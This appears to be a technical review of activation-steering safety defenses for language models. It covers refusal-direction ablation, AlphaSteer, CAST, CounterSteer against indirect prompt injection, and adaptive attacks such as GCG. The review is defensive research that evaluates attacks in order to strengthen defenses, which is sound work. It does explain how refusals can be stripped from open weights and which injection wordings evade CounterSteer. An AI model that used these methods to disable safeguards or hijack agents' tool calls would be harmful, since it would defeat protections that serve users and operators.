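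### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model might also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes experiments by Zhao and colleagues that support this. They took a harmfulness direction from the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens that follow it, and found they could manipulate the two separately. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the harmfulness signal remained.

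This may help explain an apparent conflict in earlier work. Arditi and colleagues studied a nonsense string that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing a harmful request when appended to it. The string reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, partly by drawing the model's attention away from the instruction. Zou and colleagues had earlier reported that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if the two groups measured different signals.

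However, a harmfulness direction is easy to misread. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed one at the last token of the instruction for 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained how strongly the direction appeared. The vector may have been tracking how the prompts ended, and the researchers decided not to use it as a comparison for refusal. Finding a difference between harmful and harmless prompts is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents harmfulness. This does not overturn the finding of Zhao and colleagues, who tested their directions by intervening on them.

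If the model's harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, a defense that measures harmfulness could keep working after someone removes the refusal direction. Keeping the harmfulness vector secret would add little protection, because the attacker could also estimate it from labeled prompts.

### Do newer models resist removal?

Arditi and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. The most recent broad comparison, published by Young in November 2026, covered five pairs of older and newer open-weight models. An automated search tried 100 versions of each edit and kept the one with the fewest refusals among those that did not change the model's responses to harmless prompts too much. Young then tested each edited model on 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used, and counted the refusals with WildGuard, an automatic judge.

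Some edits removed one or more refusal directions. Another method estimated no direction and adjusted the weights by optimization.

| Older and newer model | Refusal before editing | Change in remaining refusal, direction-based edits | Change in remaining refusal, optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8%, 89.9% | +10.7 points | +34.4 points |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3%, 89.3% | +4.7 points | −26.0 points |
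| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2%, 84.1% | +36.9 points | −2.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7%, 73.6% | −1.2 points | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1%, 88.5% | +17.3 points | +14.2 points |

A positive change means that the newer model kept more of its refusals. After direction-based edits, the newer releases refused between about 1 point less and 37 points more than their predecessors. Part of this difference arose because the newer Qwen and Mistral models already refused more before editing. Adjusting for that brings the direction-based increases in both Qwen pairs close to zero. The OLMo models had nearly equal starting rates, so their increase is better evidence of resistance to the edit.

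The OLMo increase is also the only one that clearly stands out from chance. Young ran each edit once on the four larger pairs. On the smaller pair, a second run with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Young used that variation as a guide to consider two models of the noise, and only the OLMo increase exceeded the noise under both.

The Gemma increase came entirely from the 200 of 972 prompts that Young had compiled from collections of requests for malicious code. On the other prompts, direction-based edits left Gemma-4 with a refusal rate 6.8 points lower than Gemma-2's. No person checked the labels from the automatic judge, WildGuard, which comes from the same developer as the OLMo models, though a second judge gave a similar OLMo increase of 32.3 points.

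The remaining refusal rates do not measure how well a model would withstand a determined attacker, because the search had a fixed budget and others had already published edited copies that refused far less. One public copy of Olmo-3.1 refused 0.7% of the prompts, while the lowest rate from Young's main edits to that model was 10.8%. Resistance to removing a direction therefore did not mean that refusals were hard to remove. None of Young's edits used a vector or matrix from a steering defense.

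### Strengthening refusal with the same direction

Defenders can also use the direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, propose Rank-One Safety Injection, which finds a direction $\hat{s}$ by the same difference in means and writes more of it into the weights:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}.$$

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $t$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar{w}^{\top}t)$ units of $\hat{s}$ to the output, where $\bar{w}^{\top}t$ is the average of the entries in the original output $Wt$. If the original output is (1, 3), that average is 2, so with α = 0.5 and $\hat{s}$ = (0, 1) the new output is (1, 4). The average could also be negative, which would reverse the direction of the edit, so the formula alone does not guarantee more refusals.

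Refusals increased in the experiments. The team used 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to find each direction and tested nine chat models on 550 harmful requests. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. On jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. General abilities changed little in most cases, but the share of harmless requests that the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) answered fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

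Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried the method on Dolphin models, whose makers had trained them not to refuse. These models refused too rarely for the usual subtraction to find a useful direction, so the researchers temporarily instructed them to reject harmful requests, computed the direction from the resulting refusals, and then removed the instruction. The edit raised the share of harmful requests that a three-billion-parameter Dolphin model refused from 50.0% to 86.0%. When the researchers computed the direction without the instruction, the edit lowered the refusal rate to 33.6%.

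This is useful to a company that wants its own copy to refuse more often, but it gives little protection against someone who controls the weights. Ablating $\hat{s}$ from the strengthened matrix gives

$$(I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^{\top})(W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}) = (I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^{\top})W,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The added term disappears completely, whatever the strength, and the result is the same as ablating $\hat{s}$ from the original model. An attacker who had to estimate the direction would remove slightly less. With a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the estimate and $\hat{s}$, for example, a push of about 44% of the original length would remain, at right angles to the estimated direction. Publishing $\hat{s}$ would close that gap for someone who had only the strengthened weights. For models like those in the experiments, the attacker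 could download the original checkpoint instead.

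## What does a published steering matrix reveal?

AlphaSteer is a defense that steers only when a request looks harmful. Its steering matrix reveals just two vectors, even though a matrix for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation has nearly 17 million entries. One is a refusal direction, which outsiders can usually estimate for themselves. The other is a test for harmful input, which depends on the examples the designers chose.

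### How AlphaSteer builds its matrix

*AlphaSteer* uses the rule $x' = x + \lambda Mx$, where $M$ is designed to make $Mx$ zero for harmless requests and equal to a refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones.

The first step uses harmless prompts. The researchers record the activation at the last token of each prompt and place these activations side by side as the columns of a matrix $B$. They need $MB = 0$, so they look for directions in which the harmless activations have no component. These are the eigenvectors of $BB^{\top}$ whose eigenvalue is zero. If $BB^{\top}u = 0$, then $u^{\top}BB^{\top}u = \|B^{\top}u\|^2 = 0$, which means that $u$ is at right angles to every column of $B$. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $U$, the matrix

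$$P = UU^{\top}$$

keeps the part of an activation that lies along those directions and deletes the rest. Since $PB = 0$, any matrix of the form $M = AP$ leaves the harmless activations alone, whatever $A$ is.

Real activations vary too much for many eigenvalues to be exactly zero, so the researchers treat the smallest 60% as zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, that assigns 1,638 dimensions to harmless activations and leaves about 2,458 in which the matrix can act on harmful ones. On harmless test prompts, the 1,638 dimensions held between 95.9% and 99.3% of an activation's squared length, depending on the layer, and the rest fell in the other dimensions.

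The second step uses harmful prompts, whose activations form the columns of $H$. Each of them should produce the refusal vector, so the target is a matrix $R$ that contains one copy of $r$ for every harmful prompt. The researchers choose $A$ to minimize

$$\|APH - R\|^2 + \gamma\|AP\|^2.$$

The first term penalizes outputs that differ from $r$. The second, whose weight is $\gamma$, penalizes large entries and so guards against overfitting. Setting the derivative to zero gives $A(PHH^{\top}P + \gamma P) = RH^{\top}P$, and therefore

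$$A = RH^{\top}P\,(PHH^{\top}P + \gamma P)^{+}.$$

The symbol + marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it is not zero and returns zero on the others. Because the solution is a formula, fitting took only 90 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20 minutes to train the model to refuse using the same amount of data.

### How well it defends

The researchers tested three models against seven jailbreaks, each applied to 100 harmful questions, with GPT-4o judging whether the model had refused. The average share of attacks blocked rose from about 49% to 92% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 21% to 97% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 25% to 98% on Gemma-2-9B. Each model's average score on four usefulness tests changed by less than two points.

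Adding the same refusal vector $r$ to every activation blocked at least 99% of attacks, but it made the models nearly useless. One of the four tests consists of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama answered 92.4% of them with no steering, 4.0% with the fixed vector and 91.2% with AlphaSteer. The refusal vector is enough to produce refusals, and the rest of the matrix is meant to limit refusals to harmful requests.

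The defense can be sensitive to its strength setting. At the strength chosen for Llama, it blocked 84% of one version of FlipAttack, which disguises a request by flipping characters or words. At nine-tenths of that strength it blocked 18%.

### Two vectors inside the matrix

What follows is a derivation from AlphaSteer's equations, not one of the paper's experimental findings. Every column of the target matrix is the same vector, so $R = r\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Let $s = H\mathbf{1}$ be the sum of the harmful activations. Then $RH^{\top} = rs^{\top}$, and substituting this into the formula for $A$ gives

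$$M = AP = r\,w^{\top}, \qquad w = (PHH^{\top}P + \gamma P)^{+}Ps.$$

The matrix therefore has rank one. Each of its columns is a multiple of $r$, and each of its rows is a multiple of $w$. Applied to an activation, it gives

$$Mx = (w^{\top}x)\,r.$$

The number $w^{\top}x$ scores how harmful the input looks, and the matrix pushes the activation along the refusal vector $r$ in proportion to that score. The vector $w$ does not depend on $r$. A regression with a target of 1 for every harmful activation, using only the directions that $P$ keeps, would give the same $w$.

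A three-dimensional example shows the calculation. Suppose that harmless activations all lie along the first axis, the only harmful activation is (1, 2, 0), the refusal vector is (0, 0, 1), and $\gamma = 1$. Then $P$ deletes the first coordinate and keeps the other two, so the harmful activation becomes (0, 2, 0). The matrix $PHH^{\top}P$ has a single nonzero entry, 2 × 2 = 4, in the second position on its diagonal. Adding $\gamma P$ makes the diagonal (0, 5, 1), and its pseudoinverse has the diagonal (0, 0.2, 1). Multiplying by (0, 2, 0) gives

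$$w = (0,\ 0.4,\ 0).$$

The harmful activation scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so with $\lambda = 1$ steering adds (0, 0, 0.8) to it, giving (1, 2, 0.8). The added vector is shorter than the full refusal vector because of the penalty on large entries. A harmless activation such as (1, 0, 0) scores zero, so steering leaves it unchanged.

The full matrix in this example is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

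The matrix does not move any activation whose second coordinate is zero. Those activations fill a plane, but the harmless ones occupied only a line. In a real model with 4,096 dimensions, the activations that score zero fill a 4,095-dimensional space. The matrix does not reveal $P$, and an activation it does not move may still be harmful.

AlphaSteer fits a separate matrix at each layer it steers. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the 17 million entries in each matrix could be stored as two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total. Applying the vectors instead of the full matrix would take thousands of multiplications per token rather than millions.

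This also means that AlphaSteer's risk of overfitting is much smaller than the size of its matrix suggests. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau et al., 2025) argues that the method is prone to overfitting when data are scarce, because the number of values it has to learn grows with the square of the activation's size. But the regression determines only $w$, since $r$ is fixed beforehand. Overfitting is still possible, because $w$ can vary in about 2,458 dimensions on Llama-3.1-8B and was fitted to 2,000 harmful prompts.

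The factorization requires a linear regression and a constant target. When the researchers replaced the linear regression with a small neural network, Llama blocked about as many attacks, but its average usefulness score fell from 67.3 to 56.1.

### What could an outsider rebuild?

Anyone with the weights could estimate $r$. AlphaSteer computes it from 720 harmful prompts in four public collections, as the average activation for prompts the model refused minus the average for those it answered. An outsider could run these prompts through the same model, or contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues did.

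The harm test $w$ depends more on the designers' choices. They used about 14,000 harmless prompts to compute $P$, including general instructions and mathematics problems, and 2,000 harmful prompts for the regression. These prompts are also public, and the paper names the collections. So for AlphaSteer as published, releasing the fitted matrix would save a reader from having to assemble the prompts, record the activations and run a short calculation.

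A company might instead fit a matrix to attacks it had seen on its own service. The refusal direction would probably be close to what outsiders could estimate, but $w$ would contain information they did not have. The harmful activations enter the formula for $w$ only through their sum and through $PHH^{\top}P$, and the result is one vector per layer. If the company used thousands of examples, that vector could not identify the individual activations, let alone the prompts. A matrix fitted to a few secret examples would reveal more about each of them. With just one example, $w$ would point exactly along the part of its activation that $P$ keeps, as in the worked example, where (0, 0.4, 0) is parallel to (0, 2, 0).

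The experiments give some indirect evidence that an outsider with plenty of prompts could probably build a working substitute for the test from different public data. Leaving out all the mathematics prompts made little difference to how well the steered models solved mathematics problems. On a set of school problems, Llama's accuracy stayed at 84% and Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%. But when the researchers cut the harmless prompts from 14,000 to 3,000, Llama's average usefulness score fell from 67.3 to 52.9. A missing topic seems to harm the test less than a small sample does. Even if a substitute worked, it might not make the same mistakes as the original.

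### Conditional steering keeps the two parts separate

AlphaSteer merges a test and a push into one matrix. An earlier method publishes them as separate items. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call it CAST. It has a condition vector $c$, which represents a kind of request, and a behavior vector $v$, which produces refusal. The rule is

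$$x' = x + f(x)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(x,\ \text{proj}_c\,x) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, $\text{proj}_c\,x$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and the cosine measures how large that part is relative to the whole activation. Suppose $c$ = (0, 1, 0) and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.5. The harmful activation from the earlier example, (1, 2, 0), has a cosine of about 0.89, so it receives the whole behavior vector. A nearly harmless activation, (1, 0.1, 0), has a cosine of about 0.10 and receives nothing. AlphaSteer has no threshold, so it would give the second activation a small push of 0.04 units.

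The condition vector is of limited use without the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. On one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule triggered refusal when the similarity was below 0.048 rather than above it. Lee and colleagues find these settings by trying many combinations on labeled prompts. This search takes up most of the time needed to reproduce their experiments, though most of the experiments take less than an hour.

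They tested the result on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones. A Qwen 1.5 model's refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on the harmless ones.

CAST files can also disclose an operator's policy. Lee and colleagues made separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and combined them into rules such as refusing a request if it concerns hate speech or legal opinions. Anyone who obtained a set of labeled conditions would learn which subjects the operator had restricted and where it had set each threshold. Lee and colleagues also removed refusals for chosen categories by subtracting the behavior vector, though this adds little to what someone with the model's weights could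 already do.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a similar division. They train a linear classifier at each layer to estimate how much a token's activation resembles unwanted content, then use the estimate to scale the operator's chosen steering method. A published copy of that defense would also contain these classifiers alongside the steering.

### What do the tests respond to?

A harm test's accuracy is limited by the examples used to build it, and both methods sometimes respond to features unrelated to harm. AlphaSteer reports that running CAST on its three models reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems to zero. It also reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, most of the mathematics prompts fell on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal.

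Better tuning can avoid that failure. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tuned both methods on separate validation data and found that CAST lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.07 points. But they also found damage that a broad test would miss. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbors, half of which kept the request's structure and half of which reused its alarming words.

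| Model and defense | Harmful requests and variants refused | Harmless neighbors not refused | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 40.1% | 98.6% | |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | −4.88 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CAST | 82.5% | 82.4% | −3.44 points |
| Mistral-7B, none | 32.2% | 99.2% | |
| Mistral-7B, AlphaSteer | 73.2% | 95.8% | −10.29 points |
| Mistral-7B, CAST | 67.5% | 91.4% | −1.16 points |
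| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 31.2% | 97.1% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, none | 18.2% | 98.8% | |
| Gemma-3-4B, AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.20 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 points |

AlphaSteer did better than CAST on both kinds of prompt for every model, but it lowered MMLU scores more. Its results were also weaker than in the original paper, where it barely affected usefulness. Llama-3.1-8B is the only one of these four models that the original paper also tested, and the two studies measured usefulness differently, so the newer results do not contradict the earlier ones. They do suggest that AlphaSteer's side effects depend on the model and the test.

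The Llama result is the most informative about what a harm test contains. AlphaSteer made that model refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbors. Canesse and colleagues found that most of the added refusals involved neighbors with the structure of a harmful request, and few involved neighbors that shared only its words. On that model, $w$ apparently responded partly to how a request was laid out. Someone who has the fitted $w$ has a record of such quirks, which may differ in a version they fit themselves.

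### Ablating refusal while the steering is on

Truong compared several defenses by how much refusal remained after ablation. For each defense, Truong re-estimated the refusal direction with the defense in place, then removed that direction from the model's weights.

| Model and defense | Refusal score before ablation | Refusal score after ablation | GSM8K accuracy before ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
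| Llama-3-8B, none | 10.03 | 5.69 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaSteer | 10.02 | 5.68 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAST | −0.26 | −0.60 | 0.032 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 7.12 | −16.01 | 0.562 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 5.63 | 0.88 | 0.168 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CAST | 7.38 | −12.40 | 0.508 |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Truong does not define the refusal score, except to say that higher values mean more refusal. It may be the log-odds score that Arditi and colleagues used, which compares the probability that a reply opens with a typical refusal token to the probability that it does not. On that scale, zero means the two are equally likely. But the undefended Llama model would then still strongly favor refusal after ablation, which is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' finding that Llama-3 8B almost entirely stopped refusing. Either the scale is different or this ablation was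 less effective. It is safer to use the scores to rank results within each model than to treat them as refusal rates.

AlphaSteer gave no benefit on Llama. Its accuracy and its scores before and after ablation almost match those of the undefended model, so the steering may have been too weak to have much effect. On Gemma it raised the score after ablation by nearly 17 points, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 0.562 to 0.168, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Even before ablation, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2% to 9%. The AlphaSteer paper reported no loss on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems with Gemma-2-9B, so Truong's version was probably much stronger or less well fitted. Truong gives no settings for it.

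CAST had broken the Llama model before ablation, so the score after ablation is uninformative. Gemma with CAST kept most of its accuracy but retained only slightly more refusal than the undefended model.

The Gemma gain probably arose because the steering kept adding a refusal component that the edited weights no longer produced. If so, the gain would last only while the steering was on. Turning the steering off would leave the ablated model with no defense, and in that state it scored −16.01. The gain would matter mainly if someone ablated a model and left its steering on.

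### An attack with access to the steering

*AlphaSteer* also reports a defense-aware test, in which the GCG attack had full access to the steering. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply. Llama-3.1-8B blocked 57.5% of the attacks with no steering, 79.5% with the fixed refusal vector and 95.5% with AlphaSteer.

This is better evidence than a test with ready-made jailbreaks, but it is not a thorough attempt to break the defense. GCG is a general-purpose attack, and the researchers do not describe changing its objective to exploit how AlphaSteer works. They also gave GCG a fixed search budget, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

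The paper's main comparison also included GCG prompts, apparently prepared without access to the steering. The fixed vector blocked 100% of them and AlphaSteer blocked 97%. Access to the steering therefore seems to have helped the attack considerably against the fixed vector and very little against AlphaSteer. But the two tests may have used different questions and steering strengths, and the researchers did not design them to measure how much access helps.

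## Does it help an attacker to be given the exact steering vector?

In the most direct test so far, having the exact steering vector gave attackers little help. Russinovich gave simulated attackers the vector and strength used in his CounterSteer defense, and they got past it in 2 of 52 cases. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A search that used no vector found a much bigger weakness in the same defense.

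### A defense the attacker cannot switch off

CounterSteer protects AI agents, language models that use tools such as an email reader or a web browser. It aims to stop them from obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in the text they retrieve, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

As in the earlier example, the defense subtracts a fixed amount of a direction and then restores the activation's original length. While the model reads a tool's output, CounterSteer replaces each activation $x$ at a few chosen layers with

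$$x' = \|x\|\,\frac{x - a\hat{d}}{\|x - a\hat{d}\|},$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the fitted direction and $a$ is the amount. The edit applies to every token of tool output, harmless or not. It does not apply to the user's request or to the model's reply.

In the hosted-service position, the attacker cannot switch off the steering because it runs on the operator's server. They also cannot avoid it by making their text look innocent, because no detector controls when it is applied. They have to find text that works despite the steering.

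Russinovich tested CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b with 180 cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents. Hidden instructions succeeded in 47.5% of cases without the defense and 7.9% with it, and the agent kept 94.4% of its performance on ordinary tasks. In all 14 remaining successes, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved text. Russinovich treats that as a separate problem, since the agent is arguably doing what its user asked. Steering lowers performance more when the model has to reason about the retrieved text. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions placed inside tool output fell from 81.0% to 70.2%.

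### Why researchers give attackers the defense

Russinovich also replayed 2,018 texts that had succeeded in a public contest to attack email agents. They worked in 128 of 2,052 episodes on the undefended gpt-oss-20b and in none with CounterSteer. However, the contestants had written their texts to beat other models and other defenses, so this result doesn't show how well CounterSteer resists someone trying to beat it.

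Defense-aware evaluation became standard in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. By 2020, researchers already expected the inventors of a defense to attack it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed that this was not enough by circumventing thirteen defenses from leading conferences, all of which the inventors had tried to test with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the team concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test because the attack has to fit the particular defense.

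The same thing has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. JBShield, a jailbreak detector, had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed attacks against it that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average.

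These tests also matter for deciding whether to publish a defense. Publishing helps attackers little if the defense holds against a well-designed attack by someone who knows everything about it. A defense that works only while attackers are ignorant of it depends on secrecy. Russinovich gives this reasoning for handing over the vector. But a failed attack is good evidence only if the attack was strong, and the thirteen defenses from 2020 had all survived weaker attempts.

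### From the public recipe to the exact vector

Russinovich simulated three attackers who used GCG, the gradient-based text search, against gpt-oss-20b. Each attacker wanted the agent to call a tool of the attacker's choice, which Russinovich calls tool hijacking.

The least informed attacker had only the public weights and optimized text against the undefended model. Another attacker also had the published recipe for CounterSteer. This attacker fitted their own vector, which had a cosine similarity of 0.974 to 0.977 with the real one, and optimized text against their own defended copy. The best-informed attacker had the real vector and its strength.

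| What the attacker had | Successes against CounterSteer | 95% interval | Same texts with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | 0 of 8 | 0% to 32.4% | 5 of 8 |
| Public weights and recipe | 0 of 12 | 0% to 24.2% | 5 of 12 |
| Exact vector and strength | 2 of 52 | 1.1% to 13.0% | 22 of 52 |

The attacker with the recipe also failed in all 12 cases against their own copy, where they could read every gradient. The small mismatch between the two vectors therefore does not explain the failure.

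The refitted vector came so close partly because the attacker used the same 24 samples, each of which Russinovich's program turns into 24 variants. The attacker generated new labels for whether the model had obeyed, but copied two other ingredients from the release. When Russinovich added 12 samples to the original 24 and fitted a vector to them all, its similarity to the real one was only 0.884 to 0.909. He did not run an attack with that vector, so the experiment does not measure how well an attacker would do if the operator kept its fitting examples private.

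For a defense released as fully as CounterSteer, the vector file adds very little to the recipe.

### What can 12 or 52 cases show?

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard way of showing which underlying success rates fit a small sample. When an attack never succeeds in $n$ cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is

$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}.$$

With no successes in 12 cases, the upper end of the confidence interval is 24.2%, so the result is compatible with an attack that works almost a quarter of the time. Lowering the upper end to 5% would take 73 cases without a success. Russinovich had planned 16 cases, but part of the computation did not finish.

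The 52-case result is more informative. Without the defense, a plain injection with no optimized text succeeded in 26 of the same 52 cases. CounterSteer evidently kept most of its effect after the attacker learned the vector. The attack still worked in about one in 26 cases, which could matter to someone who can plant text where many agents will read it.

These numbers cannot show whether the exact vector is more useful than the refitted one. If both attacks were equally effective, both successes would fall in the larger group by chance about two-thirds of the time. The attack with the exact vector also searched for longer. An earlier, shorter run with the same vector had no successes in 16 cases, so the longer search may account for the difference.

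The plain injection against the defended model is a better comparison. It succeeded once in the same 52 cases, in a different case from the other two. Going from one success to two is very weak evidence that knowing the vector helps. Reliably distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 4% one would require about 1,100 cases in each group.

The result may also overstate how well the defense works, because the 52 cases came from the development set that Russinovich used while tuning CounterSteer. For example, he reports that one variant of CounterSteer beat the chosen version throughout development, but on one set of 24 cases in the final test, attacks succeeded against the variant 16.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the chosen version.

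Russinovich does not count his gradient tests on a second model, Qwen3-30B, as evidence of robustness. No attack succeeded, but there were only 16 samples, and many searches were still improving when they stopped. He also did not try optimizing text so that its activations contain little of the fitted direction, which is a natural use for the exact vector. An attacker who tried this might gain more than these results suggest.

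### A bigger weakness, found without the vector

CounterSteer does much worse against parameter manipulation, where the agent makes the tool call its user wanted but fills in a detail chosen by the attacker. The agent might send the right report to the wrong address.

Russinovich tested this with a search that needed only the agent's replies. For each of 18 development samples, the attacker tried 24 wordings of the hidden instruction, and at least one wording worked in 13 samples. In the same kind of search for tool hijacking, the attacker succeeded in only 3 of 18.

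Having many tries does not fully explain the 13, because some requests are evidently much easier to corrupt than others. Each attempt at parameter manipulation succeeded 30.3% of the time on average. If attempts were independent, 24 would almost certainly break every sample, but all 24 failed on five samples.

The figure of 13 also depends on Russinovich's looser definition of success. Under the strict definition, which requires the attacker's exact text, only 1 of the 18 samples failed.

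He ran the same search against three other defenses. Spotlighting marks retrieved text in the prompt so the model can recognize it as data. CachePrune removes parts of what the model has stored about the text it read. SecAlign retrains the model to ignore injected instructions.

| Defense on gpt-oss-20b | Samples broken, of 18 | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 | 59.5% |
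| CachePrune | 17 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer did best of the three defenses that don't change the model's weights. SecAlign did best overall by far, although its training had included the same kinds of wording that the search used.

The weakness is likely because CounterSteer acts too early, editing activations only while the model reads the tool output. Russinovich trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether it would adopt the attacker's detail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.527 with activations from the hidden instruction itself, and between 0.824 and 0.903 with activations from the moment the model wrote the detail into its tool call. Between those two points, the model often quoted the instruction in its reasoning and then adopted it. Steering during the reply as well still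 left 11 of 18 samples broken.

Some of the most effective wordings were bland. Russinovich had fitted the direction mainly to instructions that claim authority, and a mild request contains less of what the defense removes. An attacker could learn this from the paper's text without opening the vector file. For this defense, the description of the weakness is probably more useful to an attacker than the vector.

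### Why the gradient attack on this weakness is inconclusive

Russinovich also tested the gradient attack on parameter manipulation, again with the exact vector and 52 cases. Only one case counted as a success, and the plain injection had produced identical output in that case. Taken alone, this result might suggest that knowing the vector doesn't help against the defense's weakest point.

But the attack targeted the wrong behavior. It searched for text that would make the model write the corrupted tool call immediately, whereas the model reasoned first in all 306 real cases of parameter manipulation that Russinovich examined. A second version of the attack allowed for that reasoning, but the search stalled in 51 of 52 cases. The one apparent success was a scoring error, because the model had quoted the injected text without adopting it.

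The optimized text was also weak without the defense. In the two experiments, it succeeded in 28 and 29 of 52 cases on the undefended model, while the plain injection succeeded in 38 and 34. This makes it a poor test of the defense, so Russinovich does not present the result as evidence of robustness. The vector might or might not help a better-designed attack.

### Can an attacker exploit the published formula?

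An attacker who knows the formula might look for a way to weaken the edit. CounterSteer subtracts the same amount from every activation and then restores the original length, so it turns long activations less than short ones. In the earlier example, subtracting three units of (0, 1) from (2, 5) gives (2, 2), a turn of about 23 degrees. Doubling the activation to (4, 10) and subtracting the same amount gives (4, 7), a turn of only about 8 degrees. The defense would therefore be weaker on text that produced longer activations.

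The increase in activation length would not have to be large to weaken the defense. Russinovich reduced the steering strength to match activations 25% longer than usual, and the success rate of parameter manipulation on 52 web-page cases rose from 9.6% to 59.6%. At half strength, the success rate was 92.3%, higher than the 80.8% with no defense.

But he could not write text that had this effect. Across 14 kinds of modified text, the best lengthened the hidden instruction's activations by 0.6%, and attacks succeeded no more often than before. An attacker could see from the formula what to aim for, but achieving it was much harder, at least for the kinds of text tested on this one model.

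### When the numbers themselves are the secret

An operator could use a random direction so that nobody could refit it from a published recipe, but the evidence suggests that this would weaken the defense. On one set of 141 cases, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with CounterSteer's fitted direction and 19.1% of the time with a random direction of matching strength. Russinovich tried only six random directions on that set, too few to be conclusive.

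*SpanKey* avoids that problem by training the network to depend on its secret matrix, so the numbers can be arbitrary. The matrix $B$ has a small number of rows. Each time the network runs, the program draws random coefficients $\alpha$ and forms a key,

$$k = \alpha^{\top}B,$$

which it then combines with the network's activations. Every weighted sum of the rows of $B$ is a valid key. If the rows were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for instance, any vector with a third coordinate of zero would work. Training teaches the network to answer normally when it receives a valid key and to choose a special "reject" category when it receives a wrong one. On a standard image-classification test, one such network was right 90.3% of the time with valid keys and never with wrong ones.

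Publishing $B$ would remove this protection, because an attacker who knows the matrix would have nothing left to search for. In a test with handwritten digits, a single random key made from $B$ gave 99.2% accuracy, and hundreds of further tries barely improved on it.

Keeping $B$ secret is not enough either if the attacker can retrain the weights. An attacker who had the digit network's weights but not the matrix could reach 97.9% accuracy by fine-tuning the network on 50 labeled images. A new network trained on the same images reached only 64.8%, so the attacker was recovering abilities that the protected network already had. Recognizing digits is an easy task, and the same attack might need far more data on a large language model.

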